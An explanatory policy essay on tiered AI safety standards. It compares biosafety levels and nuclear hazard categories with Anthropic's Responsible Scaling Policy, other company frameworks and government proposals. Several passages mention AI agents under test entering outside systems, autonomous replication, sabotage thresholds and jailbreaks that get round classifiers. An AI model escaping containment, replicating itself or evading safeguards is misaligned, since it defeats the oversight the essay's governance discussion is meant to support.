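# A national AI safety level standard: tiered safeguards, independent audit and incident reporting for frontier models

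## What a safety level is and where the idea comes from

A safety level standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules in which a public body sorts AI models into levels of hazard and sets the safeguards a developer must have at each level. Safeguards are the measures that lower the risk from a model: security against theft, limits on use, monitoring, and containment, which keeps the model and its actions within a boundary the developer sets. The proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. That group changes with every major release, so a law has to define it by a measurable property. One option is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Another is a capability threshold, an ability, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, that moves a model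 to a higher level.

Levels of this kind were in use before frontier models existed. US laboratories have used a four-step scale of precautions against dangerous microbes since the 1980s, and the US Department of Energy classifies its nuclear facilities by the harm an accident there could cause. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, loosely based the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on the laboratory scale.

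### The dangers at issue

Governments worry that people will misuse frontier models and that developers will lose control of them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All three companies planned for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, copy themselves without human help, or automate AI research.

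Many biological agents that could do great harm are out of reach of non-experts, who do not know how to obtain or use them. A model that supplies this knowledge increases the number of possible attackers. In August 2024, METR judged that models gave a would-be maker of biological weapons little more help than a search engine did, but models have advanced a long way since then. With cyberattacks, the concern is partly cost. People with modest skills can already break into poorly defended organisations, but automation would let them do it cheaply and on a large scale.

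The clearest form of loss of control is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers, manages its own deployment and earns the money to keep running. Such a model would need its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. METR warned that a model with this ability and access to its weights could be difficult to shut down. The European Union, the United States and 26 other countries named autonomous replication among the "severe risks" in a joint statement at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents under test entered real outside systems, which made the subject less hypothetical.

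### Company policies and public standards

Sixteen companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. They promised to assess their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below those thresholds. Under this kind of policy, the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can revise the policy. With a public standard, a government body writes and revises the thresholds, and the standard can include penalties for breaches.

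The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, made an early case for binding rules in its *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023). It argued mainly that competition between developers is too strong for voluntary guidelines to hold. It pointed to food, drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, where companies must show a regulator that they comply, and objected that Anthropic's policy let development continue as long as the company itself considered it safe. This argument is based on incentives, and in October 2023 there was hardly any record of company policies to test it against. Voluntary policies do have one practical advantage, because a developer can rewrite a poor threshold as soon as it understands the risk better, while a regulator would usually need longer.

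### Biosafety levels

A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of laboratory precautions. The United States has four levels, and each adds to the one below. The table summarizes the requirements in ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements*, a page from the preparedness office of the US health department.

| Level | Agents in use | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Standard practices on an open bench; lab coat, gloves and eye protection; a sink for hand washing |
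| BSL-2 | Moderate danger if a worker inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin | Restricted access during work; a safety cabinet for procedures that create infectious splashes or aerosols; self-closing doors; equipment to decontaminate waste |
| BSL-3 | May travel through the air and cause potentially lethal infection | All work with the agent in a cabinet; controlled access at all times; medical surveillance of staff; two interlocked doors; air that flows inward and does not recirculate |
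| BSL-4 | High risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or therapy | A separate building or isolated zone; sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply; a change of clothes on entry and a shower on exit |

St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* lists some laboratory strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* as examples of the least hazardous organisms. ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the viruses that cause Ebola disease and smallpox as examples of agents at BSL-4, the highest level.

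A biosafety level applies to a project rather than to an organism. The lead scientist sets it with the institution's biosafety staff and committee, after an assessment that covers the organism, the planned procedures and the available vaccines or treatments. Laboratories can handle the same organism at different levels, depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. Biologists rank organisms on a separate scale, the four risk groups of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), by how severe a disease they cause, whether treatments exist and how readily they spread.

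The distinction between organism and procedure carries over to AI better than the numbering does. A model that answers questions in a chat window and the same model with a code interpreter and internet access are like one organism used in two procedures, so a standard that covers only the model will miss some of the risk. In the passages that METR reproduced, OpenAI's early framework set its higher cyber thresholds for a "tool-augmented" model, which includes part of the procedure as well as the organism.

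### Guidance and binding law

The four levels come from a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH have published since 1984. The foreword to *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* calls the manual advisory and says it "is not intended to be a regulatory document", though it acknowledges that some people use it as one. It explains that no single text could foresee every combination of risk and precaution.

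The United States also has binding rules for the most dangerous pathogens. Two 2002 laws require any institution that holds, uses or transfers a "select agent" to register with the government. Select agents are pathogens and toxins on a federal list, including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin. CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, whose inspectors visit a site before it receives its first certificate. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks the records of everyone who asks for access. At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with approved access, and it carried out 196 inspections that year. Approval can be slow, and two of the new applications under review in 2024 dated from 2019. The programme approved one, and the applicant withdrew the other.

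A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately. After a theft or loss, it must also send a written form within seven calendar days, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules. A release includes any exposure of a worker and any passage of the agent beyond the primary barriers, even if nobody falls ill. The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, and none of the releases led to illness. It also received nine reports of losses. Its staff traced eight of them to record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth case. A rule that required reports only after someone fell ill would have produced no release reports that year from which regulators could learn where the barriers fail.

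If a laboratory breaks the rules, the Federal Select Agent Program can suspend or revoke its registration, refer it for civil fines or notify the FBI. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations, referred one institution for investigation and passed 14 matters to the FBI. It also reports that no laboratory worker has died from this work since the programme began in 2003. That is a good record, but it is self-reported, and we can't tell from it how careful the laboratories would have been without the rules.

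The binding rules apply to anyone who possesses a listed agent, whatever the biosafety level of the work. Of the 230 registered institutions, 65 had approval for BSL-2 work and only eight for BSL-4. Proposals for "biosafety levels for AI" therefore tend to merge two instruments, the advisory four-step scale and the mandatory list of agents.

### Hazard categories for nuclear facilities

The nuclear example relies more on calculation. Federal regulation requires the contractor that runs a Department of Energy nuclear facility to assign it a hazard category, using a method set out in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018). The numbering is the reverse of that for biosafety levels, so Category 1 is the most hazardous. An accident at a Category 1 facility could have significant consequences off the site. In Category 2, significant consequences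 would reach beyond the immediate area but stay on the site, and in Category 3 they would be local. Facilities less hazardous than Category 3 fall outside this part of the regulation.

Categories 2 and 3 rest mainly on threshold quantities. For each radioactive substance, the department calculates the amount whose release would give a person a set dose at a set distance: 1 rem, a unit of radiation dose, at just under 300 metres for Category 2, and 10 rem at 30 metres for Category 3. Most facilities hold mixtures, so the contractor divides the quantity Q of each substance by its threshold quantity TQ and adds the results:

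Q₁/TQ₁ + Q₂/TQ₂ + … + Qₙ/TQₙ

A facility falls in the category if the amounts it holds, each divided by the threshold for that substance, add up to 1 or more. Suppose a building holds 6 curies of phosphorus-32, which has a Category 3 threshold of 12 curies, and a second substance at 60 per cent of its own threshold. Neither substance reaches its threshold alone, but 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the building is a Category 3 facility.

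The contractor can then refine the result. The threshold of 12 curies assumes that an accident would release half of the phosphorus. For a solid or a solution in water, one per cent may be a fair assumption, and the threshold then rises by a factor of 0.5/0.01, to 600 curies, unless direct radiation from the material sets a lower limit. However, the analysis must assume that preventive and protective controls are absent, so a contractor cannot lower a facility's category by installing a better air filter.

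The category also depends on factors other than quantity. Category 1 covers reactors of 20 megawatts or more and other facilities that a senior official designates. A facility is in Category 2 if it has enough fissile material to risk a chain reaction, unless the contractor can rule the reaction out.

Experts have disagreed about the method even with physical quantities to measure. The staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, concluded that a variant used by the department's nuclear weapons agency lacked technical justification. They warned that it could place facilities in too low a category, and that analysts might then overlook controls that workers and the public need. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the board recommended in January 2021 that the department stop using the variant.

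A compute threshold is AI's closest equivalent to a threshold quantity, since both let a regulator set a cutoff before anyone has studied the particular case. But the same amount of computation yields more capability as algorithms improve, while a curie of phosphorus-32 released ten years from now would give the same dose as one released today. The Future of Life Institute allowed for this in 2023 by proposing that an international agency could lower the compute thresholds as algorithms improved.

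### The parts a working system needs

The laboratory and nuclear rules together contain six parts that any safety level standard would need. The biosafety manual supplies only three of them: a scale, a way to assign each case to a level, and safeguards for each level. The select agent rules add a check by someone outside the institution, a duty to report failures, and a sanction. A government that copied only the four-level scale would leave out enforcement.

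In AI, the outside check is usually called a third-party audit, in which a body independent of the developer examines the developer's safety claims and practices. Some US laws already require developers to report a "critical safety incident", though they define the term differently. Proposals also use the term "escape" for an event in which a model acts on systems outside the boundary set for it, whether or not harm follows. This is close to the definition of a release in the select agent rules.

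Under the laboratory rules, an institution must register before it takes possession of a select agent, long before any product reaches the public. An equivalent duty in AI would begin during training and cover both testing and internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model before or without public release. Developers try to confine testing to an isolated test environment, a computer system cut off from the internet and from real outside systems.

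### Where the analogy is weakest

A biosafety committee chooses a safety level before the pathogen arrives at the lab. The assessment in ASPR's *Biosafety Levels* begins with the agent's hazardous characteristics, and for a familiar pathogen the infectious dose, host range and route of transmission are already in the literature. By contrast, the AI companies that METR studied define their capability thresholds by the results of tests on models under development, so a developer has to build at least part of the hazard to find out how dangerous it is.

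The tests are also harder to interpret than an infectious dose. If a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. The baseline also shifts. In its first policy, Anthropic measured the added risk of misuse against what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks. The company acknowledged in the same document that such evaluations "are fundamentally difficult" and that people disagreed about the threats themselves.

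Florida State University's *BSL-4* explains that laboratories should handle a close relative of a BSL-4 agent at BSL-4 until they have enough data to justify a lower level. A cautious regulator could treat a new model in the same way and start it at the level of its most dangerous known relative, or one above. The rule is seldom needed in biology, because Ebola virus, for example, has few close relatives and most laboratories never handle one. In AI it would apply routinely, since every new frontier model is a close relative of the last one and probably more capable. Developers would then have to pay for the strictest safeguards with each release.

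## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and how they have changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and had issued eight more by December 2026. The early versions set out if-then rules. The company specified a capability threshold and the safeguards that a model beyond it would need, then tested its models against the threshold as they grew. If a model reached the threshold, the company had to have the safeguards in place before releasing that model or training a stronger one.

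In 2023 Anthropic had to repeat its tests at least every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods. The tests also had to leave enough margin that a model that passed would stay below the danger threshold even after a sixfold rise. The next tests would therefore come before the model could reach the threshold.

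| Level | Models it described in 2023 |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but with information too unreliable to use or no better than a search engine's |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than search engines and textbooks create, or a low level of autonomous ability |
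| ASL-4 | Not yet defined; Anthropic expected a marked jump in autonomy and in the potential for misuse |

Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2, so ASL-3 was the first level that would impose any burden on it. It promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models advanced faster than the safeguards for their level. It also promised to have the tests for each level ready by the time it built a model at the level below.

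After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area the tests could not establish the sixfold margin, and the company conceded that its methods did not allow confident predictions of that kind. It judged the risk minimal in every case and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The lapses were small and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, but it then relaxed two of the requirements it had missed. The next version of the policy extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

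### Separate standards for misuse and theft

The second major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards. Previously, the term had also covered the models themselves. The change let the company match safeguards to one dangerous ability instead of moving a whole model up a level.

Each level now has a deployment standard, which limits what people can do with a model through its normal interface, and a security standard, which protects the weights. A developer needs both, because an attacker who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. At ASL-3, the deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the security safeguards must stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Requirements vary with the audience. A model open to the public has to pass intensive red-teaming (deliberate attacks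 on its safeguards), while access controls and monitoring are enough for internal use and for trusted testers.

Anthropic weakened one of its original triggers in the October 2024 version of its policy. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could replicate autonomously would have moved to ASL-3. Under the new version, that ability only prompted further tests, because the company had decided that such abilities, at the level it first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

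### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one trial reported in the model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release, people who used Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as a control group that had only the internet. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It ruled out any need for ASL-4 and released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under ASL-2.

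The decision put the burden on the developer to show that weaker safeguards were enough. If the policy had required proof of danger, Claude Opus 4 would have been released under ASL-2 safeguards while testing continued. But Anthropic had been building the stricter safeguards since at least October 2024, and they affected a narrow class of requests. We can't tell from this case what the company would have done if they had not been ready.

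The main safeguard on the deployment side is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read the user's input and the answer in real time and can stop an answer partway through. In the plans Anthropic published in 2024, slower monitoring backed up the classifiers, with a cheap model scanning conversations and a stronger one examining anything suspicious. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and retrains the classifiers against them. Vetted users with a legitimate need can get exemptions.

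Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls. Two people must approve access to the model weights, and only approved software runs on staff computers. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights of a large model take up so much space, this limit makes theft slow and easier to notice.

Eight days before the activation, the company had narrowed the security standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders under pressure from a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated of those under state pressure. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat depends on many people reaching an unguarded model, which is more likely through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees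 capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but the change meant that the company met an easier standard than the one in force at the start of the month.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a larger gap in a Risk Report about its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access to models on those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations left no record to review.

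Anthropic then had a model search every message sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other similar gaps were now more likely. The gap meant that ASL-3 had been incomplete since the month it began. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, had not considered the feedback platforms, so an auditor who checked only the reasoning in that report could easily have missed the problem too.

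### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, called it the policy's most significant update yet. Four smaller revisions followed, and as of December 2 the latest version Anthropic listed was 3.4, from July.

Anthropic keeps the numbered levels only as names for safeguards already in use. For more capable models, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for the developer to make a strong argument that the risk is under control, but does not prescribe particular controls. The company had found that a specific list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". In March 2025, it had already dropped its promise to define each level ahead of time because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". ASL-4 never received a full set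 of safeguards. The ASLs are therefore an awkward basis for a national scale, since Anthropic has given up numbered levels for the more dangerous models that such a scale would mainly cover.

The new version also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table uses one outside benchmark, SL4, the fourth of five security levels devised at the research institute RAND. SL4 is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers.

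| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A substitute for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | ASL-3 safeguards on a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-funded teams, which probably means security near SL4 |
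| AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Regular reports on abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Full automation or dramatic acceleration of research, above all AI research | Security research projects, central logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, outside review of Risk Reports | Security near SL4, with protection against malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive |

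Anthropic says it cannot commit by itself to the industry-wide recommendations in the right-hand column. They differ most from its own commitments on security. For novel weapons, the company promises safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, which it designed to stop most attackers. It recommends that the industry defend against much stronger ones. It thinks the recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers, decided which of them had to submit a risk analysis, and ruled on whether each argument was adequate. Anthropic has also proposed legislation, including a duty to publish a risk report at least every six months.

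### The pause commitment

Anthropic's old promise to pause applied regardless of what other companies did, which the company now considers a mistake. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

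Two narrower commitments to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither commitment applies in the most likely kind of race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless; there, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

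The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. The objection is strong, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a developer behind its competitors, and Anthropic's new commitments do not hold in those conditions. However, the episode also supports the company's view that one developer's promise was a poor solution to an industry-wide problem. Anthropic could withdraw the promise by publishing a new version of the policy, and nobody outside the company could stop it. A law would bind every developer in its jurisdiction, though they would still face competition from abroad.

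Even so, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and said it hoped to formalize them over time. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. The 2023 promise covered training as well as release, and the policy in force on December 2 has no rule to stop the company from resuming releases when it likes.

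### Risk Reports and outside review

Version 3 relies on publication instead of fixed safeguards for each future level. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it does not treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable.

The roadmap has had mixed results. By October 2026, Anthropic had built an automated system for attacking its biological weapons classifiers. In all 24 comparisons, the system matched or beat the best human submission to the company's bug bounty programme, and it took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the human participants. Anthropic postponed the deadline for a security research project from May to September. It also dropped a goal on checking that its models behave as intended, partly because one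 of the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

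An outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether these conditions are met. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. Since April 2026, the trust has approved the choice of reviewers and has been able to demand a review. According to The Next Web, it did not demand a review of the August report.

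METR has nonetheless reviewed parts of the reports. In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, partly based on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found the survey too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the rating, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and judged the report's own evidence inadequate. METR dates its two reviews of the August report to October 20 and November 5, more than two months after the report was published. Reviews this late can improve the next report, but they can't affect the release of the models they cover.

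In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi admitted being wrong to doubt the value of the reports, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts that it could have withheld.

### Thresholds that move

Anthropic reworded two important thresholds in 2026 and openly described the changes in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Since May it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, which Anthropic said was closer to the threat it had in mind. Anthropic said in August, according to The Next Web, that its models did not meet the new threshold but might give relevant attackers significant help, which means they may well have met the old one.

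thezvi accepts that a developer must sometimes relax a rule, but wants much stronger grounds for it, especially when a model is about to trigger the rule. The point of an if-then commitment is to settle the response before there is a product to ship. thezvi now takes these policies seriously but not literally, and expects developers to adjust any threshold that a seemingly harmless model happens to cross. On this view the companies have mostly made sensible decisions about releases so far, and the written thresholds deserve little of the credit.

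The threshold for automated AI research has been harder still to define. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress from the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computation each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. A company could double its researchers' output and still fall far short of that. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

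On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its share prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but it is unclear whether the compulsory outside review and the commitments to delay now apply, because both depend on a highly capable model and Anthropic has not said that any released model crosses the threshold.

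### Other developers' frameworks

Other companies use similar methods under different names. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sorted dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Like Anthropic, OpenAI also took its rivals' conduct into account, and its framework already allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

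In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent, so a government could not assemble a complete standard from existing policies. Hardly any companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or a capability threshold for pausing development, and few had a systematic way to look for unidentified risks. The study measures what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and it predates Anthropic's rewrite.

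### What a government could take from the template

The most useful part of the template is that it ties safeguards to particular abilities, with separate standards for misuse and theft. A regulator could also adopt the rule Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4, that a developer who cannot rule out a dangerous ability must act as though the model has it. Anthropic's trouble with fixed lists suggests that the law should state what safeguards must achieve and leave the particular controls to guidance, which is easier to revise.

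A government would have to supply the outside decision-maker and the penalties that a company policy lacks. It would also have to set a procedure for changing thresholds, which could, for instance, keep the old wording in force for any model already in training. Inspectors would also need access to working systems, including those that contractors use, because the missing classifiers would have been hard to spot from documents alone.

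The shift from levels to arguments also makes compliance harder to check. An inspector can check whether two people must approve access to the weights, but has no comparable test for a "strong argument". Anthropic warns that one party's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Until a regulator sets out what evidence it will accept, two developers with equally dangerous models could satisfy the same rule with very different safeguards.

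## Proposals for levels set by government

Since 2023, advocates, companies, legislators and the State of California have proposed that a public body should set the rules for frontier models. Most of these proposals set a single threshold and apply the same duties to every model above it. Two others, written three years apart, call for several levels with different safeguards at each. None of the proposals described here was law in early December 2026.

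### The Future of Life Institute's four levels

The Future of Life Institute published its Safety Standards Policy on October 30, 2023, two days before an AI safety summit in the United Kingdom. The policy adopted the ASL labels Anthropic had published weeks earlier, along with most of the descriptions of the first three levels, and attached legal duties to them.

| Level | Compute trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
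|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None | None | None |
| ASL-2 | None | Register with the national authority | Pass safety audits by the authorities of every country where people can use the model |
| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ operations | Get the national authority's approval for a safety plan | Get those authorities' approval for an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set limit |
| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ operations | Get an international agency's approval for a safety plan | Give the agency a formal proof that the model meets its specifications |

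A model enters a level if it meets either the level's compute trigger or its description of abilities. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be at ASL-3 even if nobody had found anything dangerous in it, which guards against tests that miss dangerous abilities. A smaller model would reach the same level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. ASL-2 has no compute trigger, however, so developers would have to register a model before training based on abilities they could measure only afterwards.

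The Future of Life Institute reserved ASL-4 for systems that could lead to artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI able to do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human expert. The international agency that would approve these systems does not exist. Until it did, the United Nations Security Council would have to approve each one, so any of the council's five permanent members could veto it. The formal proof would have to cover alignment with human values. Such a proof requires an exact mathematical statement of the property to be proved, and nobody has one for human values, so the policy would in practice ban models at ASL-4.

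Developers would bear the burden of proof at the upper levels, as a drug company does when seeking to sell a new medicine in the United States. They would also be liable for harm from any model above ASL-1, even if the harm came from a stolen copy. The institute wanted an immediate pause on all systems that did not meet the standards, so its proposal went much further than a government version of Anthropic's policy.

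The policy is a blueprint for national laws and an international agency, and it has not been put into effect. The institute was still seeking binding rules in September 2026, when it signed a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for mandatory government standards and independent auditors to check compliance, but not for safety levels. They argued that the summer's incidents had shown the limits of voluntary transparency, because companies decide how transparent to be.

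### A federal hazard scale within six months

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy outline from November 2026, comes closest of all the proposals to a national safety level standard. The Washington Sun, a news outlet, hosts a copy, but the document names no author, sponsor or organisation, so its origin is unclear. It has no legal force, bill number or statutory text, and it does not specify whether it calls for an act of Congress or a presidential order.

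One proposal would have federal agencies write a common scale of AI hazard levels and set the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The work would fall to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. They would have six months to publish the levels and a plan for putting them into effect.

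The advantage of this division of labour over a company policy is that government weapons laboratories hold classified knowledge, so they can judge better than a developer whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon. The disadvantage is that many agencies would have to agree on one scale in very little time.

The agencies would also test the levels against real incidents. If a draft scale put a model at the lowest level even though the model had already broken into another company's systems during a test, the agencies would know they had drawn the line in the wrong place. Anthropic's 2023 levels were not checked this way because there had been hardly any incidents to use.

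The proposal's main argument is that without a shared measure, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts have more trouble deciding who is liable. It also objects that outside researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong. The Pentagon, by contrast, stations its own inspectors in weapons factories to watch the work as it happens. The proposal would therefore place federal examiners inside the leading AI companies. They would oversee only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions.

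A third part concerns AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. According to the document, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into such work, and legal protections written for conventional weapons can shield suppliers when their models fail. The proposal calls for documented risk assessments and independent tests before any military use. Contractors would have to disclose known risks, gaps in testing and significant incidents. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented its system could face civil liability and penalties.

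These penalties and the duty to disclose incidents appear only in the part on defence, although the introduction promises consequences for companies that hide known risks in general. For civilian models, the outline includes a scale and examiners but no stated penalty, even for a developer that sold a model to the public without the safeguards for its level.

The outline models its levels on both nuclear hazard categories, which are set by calculation, and biosafety levels, which rely on a committee's judgement. Federal agencies would have to choose between these methods. A formula would apply in the same way to every developer, while a committee could consider how people will use a model. The outline also does not specify how many levels there would be or whether a model's level would depend on computation, tested abilities or both.

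Six months is a short time for this work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June critique of an earlier proposal, found that the proposal's main requirements relied on methods that did not yet exist. There were no agreed measures for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and no body of certified assessors. The critique warned that the proposal gave single sentences to work that would take several years, and the same could be said of the November outline.

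Agencies could still publish a partial scale on time. Companies have been writing thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks since 2023, and the government has its own experts in both. Six months may be enough to turn those thresholds into a first set of levels for misuse, but it is probably too short for loss of control, because the basic measurements are missing.

### Anthropic's single threshold

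In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a single set of duties for the largest developers and did not ask Congress for a scale of safety levels. It had introduced the ASLs, but four months earlier it had dropped numbered levels for its own future models. Quartz reported that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

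Those developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to review them. They would also need a strong security programme for their weights and training systems. The government could block or delay a dangerous release. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with each violation. The proposal covers biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

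The financial test spares universities and start-ups the cost of compliance, but a developer's small size does not make its model less dangerous. A company with $100 million in revenue and a research budget of $800 million could train a model with ten times the threshold amount of computation and have no obligations under these rules. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress relied even more heavily on size. It defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Future of Life Institute's triggers have no financial exemption.

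In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. That goes beyond what the company had asked for in June.

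Unlike a safety level, a limit on the speed of development restricts how quickly developers can reach a dangerous ability. A scale of safety levels may not work without such a limit. If models advance two levels between rounds of tests, the safeguards will always be late.

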